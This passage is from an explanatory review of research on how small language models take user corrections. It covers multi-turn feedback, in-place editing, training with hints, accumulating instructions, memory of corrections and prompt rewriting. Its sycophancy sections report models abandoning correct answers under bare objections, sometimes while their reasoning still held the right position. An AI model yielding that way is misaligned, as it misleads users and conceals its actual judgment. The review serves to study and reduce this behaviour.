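| Gemma 3 4B, mathematics | 49.2 | 73.0 | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 14.8 | 56.4 | 75.6 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 10.3 | 38.1 | 46.0 | 69.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, science | 5.6 | 14.3 | 27.0 | 53.2 |

Repetition helps small models. On mathematics, the curve has much the same shape as for the large solvers, and all three models made about 70 percent of their total gain in the first three corrections. Gemma 3 4B improved more slowly on science, where it made less than half its gain in the first three rounds and was still improving at the end.

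Choi and colleagues also tested the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which allows a comparison with the 4-billion-parameter version. After four corrections on mathematics, the larger model had solved 59 percent of the problems it first got wrong, and the smaller model 53 percent. On science, the figures were 41 and 10 percent. The gap is probably wider on science because a hint about a calculation contains most of what the model needs, while a hint about graduate-level chemistry depends on knowledge that a 4-billion-parameter model may lack.

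The content of each message mattered more than the number of messages. In a further test, the feedback identified the faulty part of an answer but not how to fix it. After nine rounds, Qwen2.5-7B had solved 15.9 percent of the science questions, compared with 17.5 percent after a single round of full feedback. Gemma 3 4B reached 67.0 percent on mathematics after nine incomplete messages, slightly less than after two full ones. This fits the earlier finding that repeated requests for respectful text achieved almost nothing after the first. If the student has asked for "shorter" twice without success, "cut it to one paragraph" is more likely to work than asking for "shorter" again.

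Long exchanges also seem to make small models less responsive. To see how, Choi and colleagues used logic puzzles in which the model fills in a grid, for example with the name, drink and hobby of the person in each house. The feedback named up to four wrong cells and gave the right value for each, so they could track every cell from one turn to the next. They measured how many correct cells stayed correct, how many of the named cells the model fixed, and how many other wrong cells it fixed by working out what the feedback implied.

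Over ten turns, the models kept more than 90 percent of their correct cells. But they fixed fewer and fewer of the cells the feedback named, with the sharpest drop between turns five and nine. The share of other wrong cells they fixed eventually fell below 10 percent. A late correction was less likely to take effect and, when it did, less likely to carry through to the rest of the answer.

Some of that decline could be because the models fixed the easy errors first. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated each turn with only the puzzle, the latest answer and the latest feedback in the context. A long history helped the models keep correct cells, but made Gemma and Llama worse at fixing errors that the feedback had not mentioned. Its effect on the cells named in the feedback varied by model. Qwen kept accepting the feedback, Gemma benefited less and less from the history, and Llama benefited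 at first but did worse later. They suspect that models copy from earlier text in the conversation, which would preserve both good and bad content, but they did not test this directly.

### Editing the answer instead of replying to it

If old mistakes in the context interfere with corrections, one remedy is to remove them. With in-place feedback, the user edits the model's answer, deletes whatever depended on the error, and has the model continue. Suppose the student's assistant is deriving the period of a pendulum and omits a square root in the third line. She restores the square root, deletes everything after that line, and lets the model write the rest. Her edit removes the error from the context, and the model doesn't have to infer which line she meant.

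In-place editing beat ordinary feedback in every row of the table above, most clearly on science. To find out why, Choi and colleagues tried an intermediate version that made the same edit but sent the edited answer back as a new message and kept the old conversation in the context. Gemma 3 4B then solved 51.6 percent of the science questions, close to the 53.2 percent it reached with in-place editing, so most of its gain came from putting the correction in the right place. Qwen2.5-7B reached 61.1 percent with the intermediate version and 69.1 percent with in-place editing, so it also benefited from a clean context. On mathematics, the intermediate version gave Qwen no advantage over ordinary feedback.

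GPT-5-mini also made the edits in these tests, and it didn't do this very well. On a sample of Gemma's mathematics answers, only 40.6 percent of its edits were fully appropriate, and most of the others addressed only part of the feedback or deleted too much. A careful person might do better. In a small study, 15 people who had experience writing research papers used a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to summarise papers they knew. They rated in-place editing above ordinary feedback on all five questions, with the biggest difference in how tired they felt. They rated combining the two highest, and several described using messages to restructure the text and edits to polish the details.

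The method needs software that lets a model continue from a partly written answer. Most commercial services don't offer this, but it is possible with a model on the user's own computer. The method's main weakness is that the user has to know what the text should say. It also adds no instruction to the conversation. If the student deletes a table and lets the model continue in prose, the model has one fewer table to imitate in its next answer, but it hasn't been told to avoid tables.

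### Training a model to use corrections

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) treats using feedback as a skill that a model can learn, whereas the remedies so far leave the model unchanged. It opens with an example much like the student's, in which a user asks two leading commercial models to "be concise" after a long explanation. One rewrites the explanation in a few sentences, while the other replies that it will be concise from now on, without rewriting anything.

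Their method, reinforcement learning with language feedback, turns ordinary problems into short tutoring sessions between a student model and a teacher model:

1. The student model attempts a problem, and a program checks the answer.
2. If the answer is wrong, the teacher model, which can see the solution, writes a hint without giving the answer away.
3. The student model tries again with the hint in its context.
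4. The session ends with a reward of 1 if the student model reaches the right answer within a set number of turns, and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Training then adjusts the student model's weights to make rewarded sessions more likely.

The teacher can be the same model as the student, because the teacher's advantage comes from seeing the solution. In tests of the set-up, the teacher revealed the answer in about 0.3 percent of cases. The reward depends only on the final answer, not on whether the student followed the hint, so training favours whatever use of the hints leads to correct answers.

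Klissarov and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 12B, on competition mathematics with feedback and tested it on 500 new problems. They compared it with two versions trained on the same kind of problems without feedback, one on written solutions and the other on rewards for single attempts. All three improved about equally on the first try, but the lead of the version trained with feedback grew with each extra turn. The skill also carried over to programming, where the teacher saw the results of test cases. There, the model trained with feedback did better in later turns, while the one trained on single attempts barely improved on the original model.

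The broader tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model, again trained only on mathematics. On a set of hard applied mathematics problems, training with feedback brought it almost level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the next model up. The table shows its scores in other areas. A teacher still gave hints in the first three rows, but in the other ten the model worked through games, puzzles and other tasks without a teacher.

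| Task | Original model | Trained on single attempts | Trained with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), with teacher | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming), with teacher | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles), with teacher | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Aider (code editing) | 21.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |
| Circuit decoding | 17.9 | 31.9 | 26.4 |
| Eliciting user preferences | 29.3 | 27.4 | 32.5 |
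| Maze navigation | 75.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| Movie recommendations | 69.3 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| Only Connect wall (grouping words) | 53.0 | 44.8 | 72.0 |
| Poker | 36.8 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| Twenty questions | 91.8 | 91.6 | 95.5 |
| Word chaining | 36.5 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Wordle | 56.7 | 57.4 | 59.0 |

Across the ten tasks without a teacher, the average gain over the original model was nearly 5 points. The word-grouping, maze and circuit tasks accounted for more than four fifths of that gain, while the other seven improved by only about 1 point on average. Code editing and word chaining got worse, and training on single attempts worked better for circuit decoding. The training therefore transfers to new areas, but unevenly, and the only evidence of transfer in small models is Gemma's programming results.

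In the example conversations that Klissarov and colleagues published, the original Gemini model often repeated a wrong answer word for word after a precise hint, while the trained model tried something new. They also trained a version to predict the teacher's hints, so that it could criticise its own work without seeing the solution. On later attempts, this version did better with its own criticism than with an informed teacher's.

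The method has two limits for someone in the physics student's position. It makes a model more responsive to corrections within a conversation, but the corrections still disappear when the conversation ends. The second limit is that it needs answers a program can check. A program can easily check a sum, but checking whether a reply is "less formal" is much harder. Klissarov and colleagues also raise the concern that a model trained to adapt to feedback might adapt to feedback that is wrong.

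### Instructions that pile up

In most of these experiments, a correction only had to fix the current answer, but the student's corrections ("shorter", "no tables" and "show the derivation") are all meant to stay in force. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle instructions that accumulate over conversations of 50 turns. They collected instructions that users had given in real chats, such as a limit of 100 words, and dropped those that models tend to satisfy anyway. They then tested 11 models, including Qwen3-4B and the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. A turn counted as a success only if the reply followed every instruction in force.

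Average success fell by 26 percent between the first turn and the last when models were given a single instruction at the start, by 38 percent when they were given three together, and by 63 percent when the three were added one by one. The last figure is somewhat misleading, since those conversations began with one instruction and ended with three. But timing did matter, since success dropped below that of conversations with all three instructions from the start as soon as the third one arrived. These averages cover all the models, so they don't show how much worse the small ones were. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best performer, lost up to 12 percent with one instruction and 40 percent when instructions arrived one by one.

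When a new instruction replaced an old one, success returned to roughly its first-turn level, then fell faster than before. So the models could still follow instructions late in a long conversation if the instructions were recent. This suggests that restating an old instruction from time to time would help, although Canaverde and colleagues did not test it.

*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tests one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in 240 scripted conversations of up to eight turns. Users added, changed and withdrew rules about format and wording, with no more than three in force at once. The model followed 88.7 percent of the current rules at the first turn and 65.3 percent at the eighth. It followed every current rule throughout in only 27.5 percent of conversations.

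Arithmetic explains part of this. If a model follows each of *n* rules independently with probability *p*, it follows all of them with probability *pⁿ*. At 65.3 percent per rule, the student's three preferences would all be satisfied in about 28 percent of replies. Even a model that follows each rule 95 percent of the time would follow all of them in 60 percent of replies with ten rules and in less than 2 percent with 80.

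Tests with longer lists show a similar pattern. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes an experiment that gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. Once there were 80 rules, almost every reply from every model broke at least one, however the list was presented. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises earlier work in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to include up to 500 keywords. The strongest models' performance held steady up to a certain number of keywords and then declined more sharply, which simple multiplication would not predict.

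Larger models have this problem too. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested 14 models on conversations with many requirements that a program could check. On average they met every requirement in 25.1 percent of tasks, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48.4 percent. Models followed instructions about meaning far more often than instructions about format, which suggests that a correction such as "no tables" is less likely to be followed than one about meaning.

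A small model may keep following an instruction after it has been withdrawn, such as when the student asks for a one-line summary at the end of every answer, then later tells the assistant to stop. In Varshney and Yadav's conversations, Llama 3.1 8B still followed withdrawn or outdated rules about 11 percent of the time. They also cite a 2026 study by Zhu, in which the rate for an 8-billion-parameter model writing code rose from 1 to 40 percent as the number of rules grew.

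When Llama had to write out the current rules before each answer, the share of rules it followed fell from 79 to 59 percent, and its list was completely right only 0.3 percent of the time. Supplying a correct list at every turn raised the share to 89 percent. But the list had to leave out withdrawn rules, because when it included them under a heading that said not to follow them, the model still followed them a third of the time, about three times as often as with no list.

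Varshney and Yadav then trained the model to keep the list properly. It did so in 92 percent of turns in conversations like those it had trained on, but it followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before. Tracking which rules had lapsed was evidently not enough to stop the model from following them. A further short round of training on pairs of the model's own replies cut the rate from 11 percent to 4 percent in familiar kinds of conversation, and from 13 to 9 percent when a third of the rule types were new. Most of the pairs contrasted a reply that followed a withdrawn rule with one that did not. This training also lowered scores on some general tests of instruction following. Blending the weights back towards the original model reversed that drop, but also undid the improvement on withdrawn rules.

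## Does the model accept wrong corrections as readily as right ones?

Suppose the physics student's assistant leaves the square root out of the formula for a pendulum's period, and she replies "that's wrong". Another day it correctly says that the period doesn't depend on the mass, and she sends the same reply because she expects a heavier pendulum to swing faster. If the assistant apologises and changes its answer both times, the exchanges look the same, but only the first helps her.

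*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational updating, in which a model replaces a wrong answer after receiving evidence, from unsupported yielding, in which it drops a right answer after an objection that adds no information. Yielding is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. The earlier experiments on feedback resistance did not test for yielding.

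### Counting all four outcomes

To compare how readily a model accepts right and wrong corrections, a test has to challenge its right answers as well as its wrong ones. The simplest version sends the same bare objection, such as "I don't think that's right", after every answer, so the objection is justified when the answer was wrong and mistaken when it was right. The model can then keep or drop a right answer, and repair or fail to repair a wrong one.

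The table shows three invented models that each answer 100 questions, get 70 right, and then receive an objection to every answer.

| Model | Right, kept | Right, dropped | Wrong, repaired | Wrong, not repaired | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 55 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| C | 67 | 3 | 27 | 3 | 94 |

A and B have the same overall accuracy, although A ignores every objection and B gives up 15 right answers. B and C each switch between right and wrong 30 times, so counting switches doesn't distinguish them.

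Lee gives a rule for when objections help. If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *k* the share of those right answers that the model drops, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it repairs, accuracy changes by *(1 − a)c − ak*. Accuracy therefore rises only when *a* is below *c / (c + k)*. For model B, *c* is 0.5 and *k* is about 0.21, so the threshold is 0.7, which equals its starting accuracy. At the same rates, on 100 harder questions with 40 right at first, the model would repair 30 answers and lose about 9. On 100 easier questions with 90 right at first, it would repair 5 and lose about 19.

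Models sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the objection, so *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares objections with a neutral message in which the user only mentions having looked at the question again. At one early stage in the training of OLMo-3 7B, the average probability of changing a verdict after the neutral message was 0.46. Switching at random also does more harm than good, because with four options the model loses every right answer it changes but corrects only a third of the wrong answers it changes.

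### How often small models give way

Ma and colleagues measured both kinds of revision in four small models on four sets of questions. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When it answered incorrectly, it received evidence for the right answer, either as a reference note or as the user's own claim. The figures are average percentages.

| Model | Right answers dropped after a wrong suggestion | Wrong answers repaired after a reference note | Wrong answers repaired after the user's claim |
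|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

The two Llama models accepted wrong suggestions more readily than good evidence, while Qwen3-8B was much more selective. All four models made less use of evidence when it came from the user. These results are averages, and they varied widely by subject. Gemma dropped 20 percent of its right answers on mathematics problems and 96 percent on fact-checking.

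Models are better at distinguishing right suggestions from wrong ones when the suggestion comes with the question, before they have answered. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 models this way on 42,000 factual questions. On average, a right suggestion fixed 53 percent of the answers a model would otherwise have got wrong, and a wrong suggestion turned wrong 20 percent of those it would have got right. The wording "We think the answer is X" did the most damage when X was wrong, while claims of expertise made little difference.

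*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined why timing matters, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It measured how firmly a model held an answer by its lead, the log probability of that answer minus the log probability of the one the user suggests. The push is how much the suggestion reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead, so it should keep firmly held answers more often.

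Firmly held answers survived when "I think the answer is X" came with the question. When it came as a reply to the model's answer, OLMo-2 changed all of the fifth of its answers that it held most firmly, Mistral and Llama 3.1 changed nearly all of theirs, and Qwen2.5 changed about a quarter. Yao and colleagues call it compliance when a model changes its answers regardless of how firmly it held them, because evidence should move loosely held answers more easily. They also warn that a model can seem resistant to pressure just because its answers have large leads over the alternatives, which also protects its wrong answers from correction.

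These figures may overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first. Lee found that when Qwen3-4B had at most 96 tokens to respond to a bare objection, it abandoned 8.4 percent of its right answers and corrected 12.3 percent of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6 percent but corrected 43.2 percent, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The objection contained no evidence, so the model improved by working through the question again.

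An apology also doesn't reliably indicate whether the model has changed its answer. OLMo-2 7B opened about 80 percent of its longer replies by conceding to the user, but abandoned only 20 percent of its right answers.

### When the user keeps objecting

Research on repeated challenges grew out of the FlipFlop experiment, which Laban and colleagues described in *Are You Sure?* (2023). In the experiment, a simulated user asks a question, challenges the model's answer once, and asks for a final answer if the reply doesn't contain one. SYCON Bench, from *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), extended this to 500 five-turn conversations. It measures when a model first abandons its position and how often it changes sides. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) reports that, across 10 to 17 models, the average flip rate on SYCON Bench was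 34 percent in debates, 66 percent on questions with a false premise and 76 percent on questions built on stereotypes.

SYCON Bench covers only half of the four-outcome test. *FIGS* (2026) points out that the user never offers a valid reason to change, so the benchmark can't distinguish firmness from stubbornness. Model A in the invented example would get a perfect score.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap but applies pressure for much longer. A language model plays a user who is sure of a false belief and makes a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. One set of 100 questions rests on false premises, such as the idea that traffic lights detect cars by weight. A model counts as having collapsed once it states the false belief as fact. The paper's totals include questions the model didn't answer correctly at the start, so the table leaves those out.

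| Model | Correct at first, of 100 | Of these, collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B Instruct | 63 | 32% | 84% |
| Olmo-3-7B Think | 63 | 32% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 48% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92 | 46% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 | 40% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98 | 23% | 64% |

The small Olmo models resisted wrong corrections about as well as some far larger commercial models, but the comparison is rough. The Olmo models were given only the ten most recent turns, and the questions they first answered correctly were probably easier. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the conversations, including its own.

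Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the collapses they analysed. In those cases, the model's changed reply looks more like yielding to the arguments than being persuaded by them.

### Do smaller models yield more?

The evidence is mixed. The clearest evidence that models accept wrong corrections as readily as right ones comes from *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026). Aamir and Bin Adil tested eight models on trivia questions with four kinds of objection, and compared how often objections turned right answers wrong with how often they turned wrong answers right. The ratio of the first rate to the second fell from 5.0 in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 0.7 in the 14-billion version, and from 3.6 in the 1-billion Llama model to 1.0 in the 8-billion one. They had wrongly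 predicted that objections would do more harm than good at every size. Seo and colleagues also found that larger models resisted wrong suggestions better, with most of the improvement between 1 and 10 billion parameters.

Lee's results with short replies suggest the opposite. Qwen3 dropped 3.9 percent of its right answers at 1.7 billion parameters, 8.4 percent at 4 billion and 13.0 percent at 8 billion. But the smallest model also corrected only 3.3 percent of its wrong answers, so it was closer to ignoring objections than to judging them well.

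Models of similar size can also differ more than models of different sizes. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), objections without content flipped 38.6 percent of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B reliably got right, compared with 10.7 percent for Mistral 7B and 0.8 percent for Gemma 2 9B. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because benchmarks differ in their wording, their number of turns and whether they name another answer, as *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) observes. For the student, then, model family probably matters at least as much as the choice between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

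### Does training a model to take corrections make it yield more?

Klissarov and colleagues left this question open. Their training with a teacher's hints gives some reason for concern, because the teacher objects only to wrong answers, so the model is never penalised for treating every objection as justified.

Ma and colleagues ran a related test with a different training method. They trained their four models on pairs of replies that favoured changing a wrong answer when given evidence. The models got better at this in 13 of 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 7 of those 13 they also yielded more, meaning they dropped more of their right answers under pressure. On mathematics problems, the share of wrong answers that Llama 3.1 8B corrected after a reference note rose by 15 points, and the share of right answers it dropped under pressure rose by 12. On questions about obscure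 people and things, its yielding fell by 26 points. Training a model to accept evidence can therefore make it yield more, but doesn't always.

Ordinary training may be a larger cause. Yao and colleagues found that base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, mostly kept their answers when an objection gave no reasons, while every assistant version they tested abandoned more of its answers. In the Tülu 3 series, models yielded most after the first round of assistant training and less after later preference training, whereas OLMo-2 models yielded more after each stage. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a chemistry model that was told it was wrong abandoned 22 to 32 percent of its correct answers and corrected only about 6 percent of its wrong ones. The damage was greatest after preference training.

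### Training on valid and invalid objections

The obvious remedy is to train the model on both right and wrong objections. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions and recorded a branching tree of conversations, with several possible replies at each turn. A reply scored one point if its answer was right, plus the scores of all the replies that followed from it. Training then favoured the higher-scoring of two alternative replies. They balanced the examples so that accepting a good argument came up as often as resisting a bad one, and trained comparison models on only one kind of example.

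The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on new trivia conversations, half of which called for each response.

| Model and training | Right answer, wrong argument | Wrong answer, right argument | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 25.3 | 65.6 | 45.4 |
| Mistral 7B, accept only | 20.9 | 62.6 | 41.7 |
| Mistral 7B, resist only | 64.7 | 22.4 | 43.6 |
| Mistral 7B, balanced | 53.0 | 59.2 | 56.1 |
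| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 27.1 | 59.2 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accept only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, resist only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 | 61.0 |

Training only to resist made both models keep their answers, whether right or wrong. Balanced training more than doubled the share of right answers they kept, with little or no drop in how often they accepted good arguments. Training only to accept changed little, perhaps because both models already accepted about three-quarters of the wrong arguments.

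Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict almost perfectly whether the balanced Llama 8B model would switch answers, using the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the proposed one. Relying on these probabilities works for trivia a model partly knows, but helps less when the model is confident and wrong. It also doesn't apply to the student's correction "shorter", which has no right answer and which she wants the model to accept without argument. The researchers acknowledge that resistance to persuasion could make models more stubborn, and their trivia tests can't show whether models would follow requests like hers less readily.

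Ma and colleagues found that combining the two kinds of example worked less reliably. It reduced yielding and improved at least one measure of updating in 10 of 16 cases, but in only one of the four cases with Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least before training. Training models only to resist pressure was riskier. On fact-checking, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's yielding by 33 points but also cut its use of evidence by about 50 points.

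In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) added wrong suggestions to the questions used in reinforcement learning. On school science questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-3B scored 72 percent before training, 14 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning and 92 percent after training with wrong suggestions. Qwen3-4B, already at 92 percent, gained little. These scores cover only wrong suggestions, so a model could score well by ignoring users' suggestions altogether.

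Simpler remedies have been less effective. Lee added an instruction to Qwen3-4B's system prompt not to change an answer without a reason, but this had no measurable effect. When the model had to answer without reasoning, a steering vector stopped it from abandoning any correct answers, but also reduced the share of wrong answers it fixed from 13.8 to 1.5 percent.

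## Can corrections be kept as written notes or an edited prompt?

A correction saved as text can reach later chats in two ways. The physics student's software can add her one-line note to every session, or it can save each correction separately and add it to the chat when she asks a similar question.

### Saving, finding and inserting

To reuse corrections, the software stores the student's question with her message each time she corrects an answer. When she asks something new, it compares the new question with the stored ones. A separate small network turns each question into a vector, so that questions with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. A common way to compare a new question's vector *q* with a stored question's vector *k* is cosine similarity, *q·k / (‖q‖‖k‖)*, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the highest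 similarity exceeds a set threshold, the software adds the saved message to the model's context with the new question before the model answers.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7. In the first session, the student asks why a pendulum's period doesn't depend on its mass, gets a table, and types "no tables". In the second, she asks why a heavier mass makes a spring oscillate more slowly. The similarity is 0.82, so the software inserts "no tables" and the assistant explains in prose. In the third, she asks for a timetable for a lab class in which six groups measure pendulums of different masses. The similarity is 0.75, so the software inserts "no tables" again and the assistant writes the timetable as a paragraph.

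Raising the threshold to 0.8 would fix the third session, but it would also miss corrections whenever she words a related question differently. A permanent line in the prompt would avoid the search, but it would have spoiled the timetable too. A more specific note, such as "no tables in explanations", would work better, but somebody has to work out that rule from a two-word message.

### Three early systems

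*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) added this kind of memory to the much larger GPT-3. The model stated its interpretation of each question before answering, so a user could correct a misunderstanding without knowing the answer. For example, GPT-3 might treat "What word is similar to good?" as a request for a word that sounds like "good". The system then added the user's clarification to the prompt for later questions of the same kind. With simulated users, the share of word questions that GPT-3 interpreted correctly rose from 37 to 98 percent. Filling the prompt with recent feedback, whether relevant or not, reached 80 percent and cost about three times as much.

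Finding the right entry was much harder when similar cases used different words. On moral judgments about everyday situations, accuracy rose only from 34 to 45 percent, and bad retrieval contributed to about a third of the errors the researchers examined. In one case, about a person who was pleased that an ex-girlfriend had become less pretty, the software retrieved feedback about looking at someone's social media, although the relevant issue was judging people by their appearance.

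In *Reflexion* (2023), the model writes its own notes on what went wrong after a failed attempt and reads them before trying again. In a text game, a model that had failed to examine a mug under a lamp wrote down which desk the lamp was on, and succeeded on the next attempt. The method raised GPT-4's score on a set of Python programming problems from 80 to 91 percent. But on 50 hard problems in another language, Rust, reflection without the usual automatic tests lowered the score from 60 to 52 percent. Without tests to show when its code was correct, the model kept editing code that already worked.

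The appendix to *Reflexion* repeats the Python test with StarChat-beta, an open model with about 16 billion parameters, slightly above the small range. The model averaged 26 percent over eight runs both with and without reflection. *Reflexion* attributes the lack of improvement to self-correction emerging in stronger, larger models, but one weak model is little evidence for a rule about size.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced CIPHER, which learns from a user's edits without needing messages. When a user rewrites the assistant's text, the model describes a preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points". CIPHER stores that description with a vector representing the document. For a new document, it finds up to five similar earlier ones and merges their descriptions into a single instruction.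 If the user then changes almost nothing in the new text, CIPHER stores that instruction for later use.

GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user in the main tests, and the user's tastes depended on the type of document. The best versions of CIPHER reduced editing by 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails. Compared with learning nothing, using a single description of the user's tastes for all documents reduced editing somewhat for emails but increased it by 20 to 35 percent for summaries. The student's preferences also depend on what she is doing, so a single general description could leave her worse off.

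However, less editing doesn't prove that the notes are right. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) found that, in this test, how accurately a system inferred preferences correlated only weakly with how much editing its text needed.

### Rewriting the prompt from feedback

Instead of storing corrections one by one, a program can use them to revise the prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, do this in a loop:

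1. A model attempts three training tasks with the current prompt.
2. A program scores each attempt and explains in words what went wrong, such as which rules the answer broke.
3. A model reads the prompt, the attempts and the feedback, and writes a new prompt.
4. If the new prompt scores better on the same three tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool.
5. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise at random from those that hold the best score on at least one task, favouring prompts that lead on many.

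The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, which both wrote and followed the prompts. GRPO, the comparison method, changes the model's weights using only scores.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (rules about the output) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
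| PUPA (keeping private details out of requests) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

An edited prompt can therefore improve a small model more than a fairly long training run. The gains were largest where the new prompt could describe a procedure, such as searching for the document the first search missed. They were small on IFBench, the benchmark whose rules (such as answering only "yes" or "no") are most like the student's corrections.

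On four of the tasks, GEPA gained 12.4 points on average when it kept a pool of prompts, but only 6.1 when it always revised the prompt with the best score so far. On IFBench, that simpler approach left Qwen3-8B 6 points below where it started. Someone who keeps revising a single note runs a similar risk, so it makes sense to save old versions.

GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per task, mostly to check new prompts, while GRPO used 24,000. The student can't score thousands of answers by hand. A program could easily check only two of her three corrections, by counting words and looking for tables. Agrawal and colleagues note that GEPA can also use written explanations from people, though it still needs scores to choose between prompts.

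Rewriting can also lose lessons that a prompt has accumulated. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) reports that automatic revision tends to produce short, generic prompts. In one case, a model that had to rewrite all its notes at every step eventually compressed them into a much shorter summary that performed far worse. The paper proposes a growing playbook of detailed lessons instead. This suggests adding and deleting single lines in a personal file of corrections rather than asking the model to rewrite the whole file.

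### Training a small model to write prompts

In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to write prompts for another model, gpt-oss-20b. The Qwen model reads ten records, each with a question, gpt-oss-20b's answer and whether that answer was right. It then writes one prompt for all future questions. Its reward is the share of those ten questions that gpt-oss-20b gets right with the new prompt. The Qwen model is given no example prompts to copy, and it plays no part in answering questions after it writes the prompt.

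The table shows gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on new questions, in percent, with prompts from different writers.

| Prompt writer | Enigmata (puzzles) | BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | PlanBench (planning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (basic prompt) | 34.8 | 15.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 9B, untrained | 40.3 | 19.7 | 22.3 |
| Qwen 9B, trained | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 |

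Training more than doubled the gain from the small model's prompts on all three tests, and the trained model beat two much larger models on two of them. Some of this may come from getting gpt-oss-20b to reason more. Singhal and colleagues ran it at its lowest reasoning setting, on tests they had chosen because more reasoning helps. One of the prompts their model wrote forbids guessing and requires every step to be written out. Those instructions are useful, but far more general than a correction of a particular fault.

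When models revised their own prompts after seeing new failures, they gained less than 3 points in nearly every case. The exception was the untrained Qwen model on PlanBench, which gained about 9 points from a weak start. The trained model could still improve the untrained model's weaker prompts, raising puzzle scores by 9.6 points. So its own prompts may have had few faults left that it could find, and a second or third round of self-revision is unlikely to help much.

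The skill transferred unevenly. With new prompts written for each model, gpt-oss-120b gained 12.3 points on the puzzles, while Gemma 4 26B lost 3.4. On a logic test outside the training data, gpt-oss-20b scored between 53.0 and 54.4 percent with the trained writers, 50.0 percent with the untrained writer, and 65.5 percent with GEPA using GPT-5.6 Sol as its writer.

### Writing the note and obeying it

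When the same small model writes the note and has to follow it, an experiment can't show which step failed. StarChat-beta's flat score in *Reflexion* has this problem. *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (2024) found that the models writing the instructions misidentified why the other model had failed, and that the other model didn't reliably follow the new instructions. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) found that small models had limited ability to improve their own prompts. *Direct Behavior Optimization* (2025) makes a similar point about methods that ask a model to reflect on its own output, since most of them rely on abilities of the strongest models.

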